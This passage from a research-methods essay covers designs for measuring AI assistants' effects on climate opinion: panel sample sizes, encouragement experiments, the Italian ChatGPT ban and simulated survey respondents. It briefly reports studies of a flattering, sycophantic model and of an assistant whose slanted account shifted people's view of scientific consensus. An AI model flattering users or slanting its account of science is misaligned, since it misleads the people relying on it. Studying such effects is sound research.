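For a change of 1 point, n is about 38,000, as many people as in 36 surveys of the usual size. For a change of 0.1 points, n is 100 times as large, or about 3.8 million.

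A panel needs fewer people because it asks the same ones twice, so stable differences between them cancel out. If the two answers correlate at r, the panel needs n × (1 − r) people. For a yes-or-no question, this means replacing 2 × p × (1 − p) in the formula with the share of people who switch sides between the surveys. That share was about 8% in the ten-day benchmark described earlier. In the VOTER panel, 31% changed their minds about the cause of climate change over eight years.

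| Change to detect | Two separate surveys, people in each | Panel, 8% switch | Panel, 31% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,400 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 38,000 | 6,400 | 24,000 |
| 0.1 point | 3.8 million | 640,000 | 2.4 million |

Earlier answers also make experiments more precise. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues used them to predict how each person would answer later. With 2,566 people, their standard error on a yes-or-no question was 1.36 points. Without the earlier answers it would have been about 2.0, so using them improved precision about as much as doubling the sample. Even so, they could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more on that question.

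### The fall from 72% to 68%

The share of adults who said global warming is happening fell from 72% in Yale and George Mason's November 2025 survey of 1,146 people to 68% the following April. The margin of error on this difference is 3.8 points, so the fall is barely significant. Because the published percentages are rounded, the fall in the sample could have been anything from 3 to 5 points. Pollsters also weight answers to match the population, which usually widens the margin, and if it were a tenth wider, the fall would no longer be significant.

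In the same two surveys, the share who were extremely or very sure that warming is happening fell from 54% to 49%, but the share who called the issue at least somewhat important to them personally rose from 59% to 65%. That rise is larger than the 4-point fall and further outside its own margin of error. Someone who chose the question after seeing the results could have used these surveys to confirm a forecast of either rising concern or falling belief.

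### Encouraging people to ask

To isolate the effect of assistants, researchers can encourage a random subset of panel members to ask an assistant about climate, for example with a reminder or a small payment. As in the basic income experiment, they then divide the difference in average opinion between the encouraged group and the rest by the increase in the share who ask. This gives the effect on people who asked because of the encouragement.

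This design needs many more people when the encouragement is weak. Suppose asking raises agreement by 3 points, the standard deviation is 25 points, and answers before and after correlate at 0.8. If everyone in one group asked and nobody in the other did, about 390 people per group would be enough. If the encouragement raises the share who ask by only 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.6 points, and the study needs about 9,800 people per group.

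The estimate is wrong if the encouragement changes beliefs other than through the assistant's answers. For example, a reminder to ask an assistant about warming may by itself make people think that warming matters. To account for this, researchers could send the other group a reminder about climate that doesn't mention assistants.

Giving people access to information may not be enough to make them use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, describe an experiment by Chen and Yang, who gave randomly chosen Internet users in China a tool for bypassing censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it changed what they knew and believed about politics. A free assistant subscription might likewise have little effect on the climate opinions of people who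 aren't curious about the subject.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which researchers assigned Americans to follow particular creators before the 2024 election. In one group that took quizzes, people followed their assigned creators much more than a placebo group did. They scored 0.05 higher than the placebo group on an index of liberal positions at the midline survey, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.13 higher at the endline. A climate experiment that ended at the midline would have missed a similar effect.

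If panel members encouraged to use an assistant merely ask it questions they would otherwise have searched for on the web, the study may find no effect even though the answers inform them. The UK AI Security Institute found that assistants and web search raise political knowledge about equally.

Recruiting enough people may be the hardest part. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to get 4,423 participants, of whom 3,160 entered the main experiment and 2,566 finished it. At that completion rate, getting 9,800 people to finish in each of two groups would take about 38 million invitations.

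Uneven dropout can bias an estimate by more than the effect being measured. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, about 35% of people who had talked to a chatbot were missing at the follow-up, compared with 32% of the placebo group. If the extra dropouts would have scored 20 points lower than the people who stayed, their absence would raise the chatbot group's average by about 0.8 points. The basic income experiment avoided this problem because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

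Researchers should also ask panel members to answer without an assistant's help, because a survey taken with the assistant open can miss a decline in people's unaided judgment. MIT News describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged news items. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them, but by the fourth week they judged new items less accurately on their own than they had at the start.

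### Randomizing what the assistant knows

A different experiment would give every participant an assistant and randomly turn its memory on or off. This would estimate the effect of tailoring, which is the difference between the first scenario and the other two, but not the effect of having an assistant.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model could see a person's earlier chats, and whether the person discussed emotional topics or UK policy debates. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. The published results cover attachment and wellbeing, so they do not show whether memory changed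 anyone's opinion on the policies. But 89% of participants completed the four weeks, which suggests that a climate version is feasible.

Researchers can also run this kind of trial with a commercial assistant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers linked 31,857 conversations to participants' answers about loneliness and dependence, and could have asked about climate in the same way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study in which a flattering model made people feel good in the moment but did not increase their intellectual humility.

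In *Tailored to you*, people with a personalized model were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice after the first session than people with an ordinary one. The model in the memory group had no stored information at that point. But the personalized models had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers, which may have caused the difference. A test of memory alone would give both groups the same instructions and change only the stored information.

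The expected effect is also small. Giving the AI information about a person in advance added 0.43 points to persuasion in Hackenburg's political experiments. Detecting an effect that size on climate opinion would take about 19,000 people per group, even if all of them had the conversation. A test of tailored positions might need fewer people, because the answers would differ more.

One field experiment, the social media test by Velez and colleagues, did randomize the assistant's position. People whose assistant gave a favorable account of social media agreed less that scientists consider it harmful than people who received a balanced account, by 0.19 standard deviations. The difference was still about 0.1 eight weeks later but was no longer significant a week after that. An assistant that softens its account of climate science could plausibly have a similar effect on what people think scientists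 believe. However, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and had not registered this part of the study in advance.

### Bans, releases and outages

Governments and companies sometimes change access to assistants for a whole country at once. Researchers can then compare the change there with the change in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated country after − before) − (other countries after − before)

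It gives the right answer only if the countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Their total activity did not fall. Italians also used tools to get around the block more often.

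Other studies of the ban point to further difficulties. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal and also examined what happened when the ban ended, which is a useful check because an effect of the ban should reverse when access returns. But the study relied on the locations programmers gave in their profiles, and any errors in those would make the comparison less reliable.

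A month-long ban would be nearly useless for measuring how AI answers change climate opinion. At 15 climate conversations per 100 adults a year, it would prevent about 1.25 conversations per 100 adults. If each conversation would have moved one person's opinion by 2 points, the ban would change average opinion by 0.025 points. Researchers comparing two countries, with separate surveys before and after the ban, would need about 31 million people in each survey to detect that change. If half of the users bypassed the ban, they would need four times as many.

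Staggered releases can give researchers more time. Change.org, a petition site, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to measure the effect of access. People in all four countries could use other AI tools, but that would bias the result only if their use changed differently in Australia than in the other three. An AI company could also release a memory feature in stages, preferably to randomly chosen accounts, because a heat wave or election in a single comparison country could distort the result.

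When a product reaches everyone at once, researchers can't compare people who have it with people who don't, so they need another comparison. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared posts from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Its main analysis stops after six months, when relatively few people used ChatGPT. Far more did by 2024–25, but by then search engines were summarizing answers and showing Reddit threads more prominently, so the researchers did not attribute later changes to ChatGPT. Changes in climate polls are similarly hard to attribute to a single product.

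*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used a method called synthetic control to judge whether people had begun to say a word that ChatGPT favors. The researchers combined other words with a similar history into an artificial comparison. This works only if ChatGPT did not change the use of the comparison words. A study of climate opinion could compare belief in warming with beliefs that assistants seldom discuss, but it would fail if assistants also changed people's general trust in science.

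Researchers could test the forecast more directly by following Grok's users and other people before and after an update that changes Grok's climate answers. But Grok's users chose it, and some may leave because of the new answers. In a panel of 10,000 adults, about 800 would use Grok. If a tenth of them asked about climate, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

Outages are too short to change opinion measurably, and many users will ask their questions later. But outages could show what people use instead of AI, for example whether climate searches rise while ChatGPT is down.

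### Simulated respondents

Because real panels are expensive, some researchers ask language models to answer surveys in the role of particular people. In one of the most encouraging results, models that had read long interviews with 1,000 people predicted their answers almost as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later (a 2024 study cited in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026). A forecast, however, requires a model to predict how answers change.

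Proma and colleagues tested whether language models can imitate how people change their beliefs. They used 12 models and data on 341 people from their experiment on political statements, in which participants could revise their ratings after seeing other people's. Each model received a person's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same steps. The models' changes of belief were only weakly correlated with those of the people they imitated. The real participants changed less, and 11 of the 12 models followed other people's opinions more closely than the participants did. The study used models that researchers can run on their own computers and gave them short descriptions of each person, so stronger models with fuller histories may do better.

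*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three surveys, including one in which 377 Americans judged false claims about climate change. The correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.42 among the real respondents and about 0.96 among the simulated ones. Personal characteristics explained 10% of the variation in real people's belief in the climate claims, but about 76% in simulated belief. If real and simulated answers vary equally overall, the simulation exaggerates differences between types of people by a factor of √(0.76 / 0.10), or about 2.8. The simulated answers also depended little on whom a person talks to, although this helped predict the real answers.

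In a climate forecast, these errors would probably make simulated skeptics too uniform and the distance between segments too large. If models also shift their answers toward an assistant's as readily as they shift toward other people's opinions, the estimated effect per conversation would be too large as well. Simulating more respondents, even a million, would reduce the margin of error without correcting these biases.

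Simulation is more useful for the assistant's side of the conversation. Velez and colleagues replayed real users' opening messages to see how often their assistant would mention basic income. It did so in 30% of conversations under the favorable instructions and 23% under the opposing ones. In the first week of the experiment, 29% of participants given the favorable version encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those given the opposing version. The replays correctly showed which instructions would produce more mentions, but underestimated the gap.

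### Registering and scoring the forecast

A forecaster should publish the forecast before anyone collects the data, and specify the exact question, the answer options, the survey dates, the assistant versions and how to count people who answer "don't know". Velez and colleagues registered their analysis before collecting any outcomes but did not specify how they would turn a five-point scale into yes or no. They listed this among six departures from their plan. They also canceled a second follow-up because the first effect was so small, which left their predictions about how long it would last untested.

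The simplest baseline is a forecast of no change, which repeats the latest poll. Beating it proves little, because a forecast can do so without using any information about AI. If opinion is perfectly stable, the latest poll and the next one still each contain sampling error, so the no-change forecast has an expected squared error twice that of a single poll. Averaging the last four polls gives an expected squared error only 1.25 times that of a single poll, which is 37.5% lower than the no-change forecast's. The projection without AI is therefore a fairer baseline, but the forecasts with and without AI differ so little that one poll cannot show which is more accurate.

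An experiment can. The forecaster predicts the result as an interval, and a standard score for a 90% interval is

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Lower scores are better, and both wide intervals and misses raise the score. The interval should allow for the experiment's sampling error. For example, a forecaster might expect an effect of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for uncertainty about the true effect, in an experiment with a standard error of 0.8. The combined standard deviation is √(0.9² + 0.8²), or 1.2, which gives an interval from 0 to 4 points. A rival who is sure there is no effect would allow only for sampling error and give −1.3 to 1.3. If the experiment finds 3 points, the forecaster scores 4, the width of the interval. The rival misses by 1.7 points and scores 2.6 + 20 × 1.7, or 36.6. If the experiment finds 0.5 points,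 both intervals contain the result, and the rival's score of 2.6 beats the forecaster's 4.

The forecaster should score each starting segment separately, because a forecast that is too high for skeptics and too low for the Concerned can still get the average right.

In the basic income experiment, the hidden arguments moved opponents of a basic income more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022 standard deviations), but the order reversed in the open conversation, which moved supporters more (0.42 against 0.22). The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data and think the first difference arose partly because the assistant argued against basic income less often. A climate forecaster who registers separate predictions for skeptics and the Alarmed can't choose the convenient comparison after seeing the results. One miss should not be enough to reject the forecast, because if the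 errors are independent, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals for six segments will include at least one miss 47% of the time.
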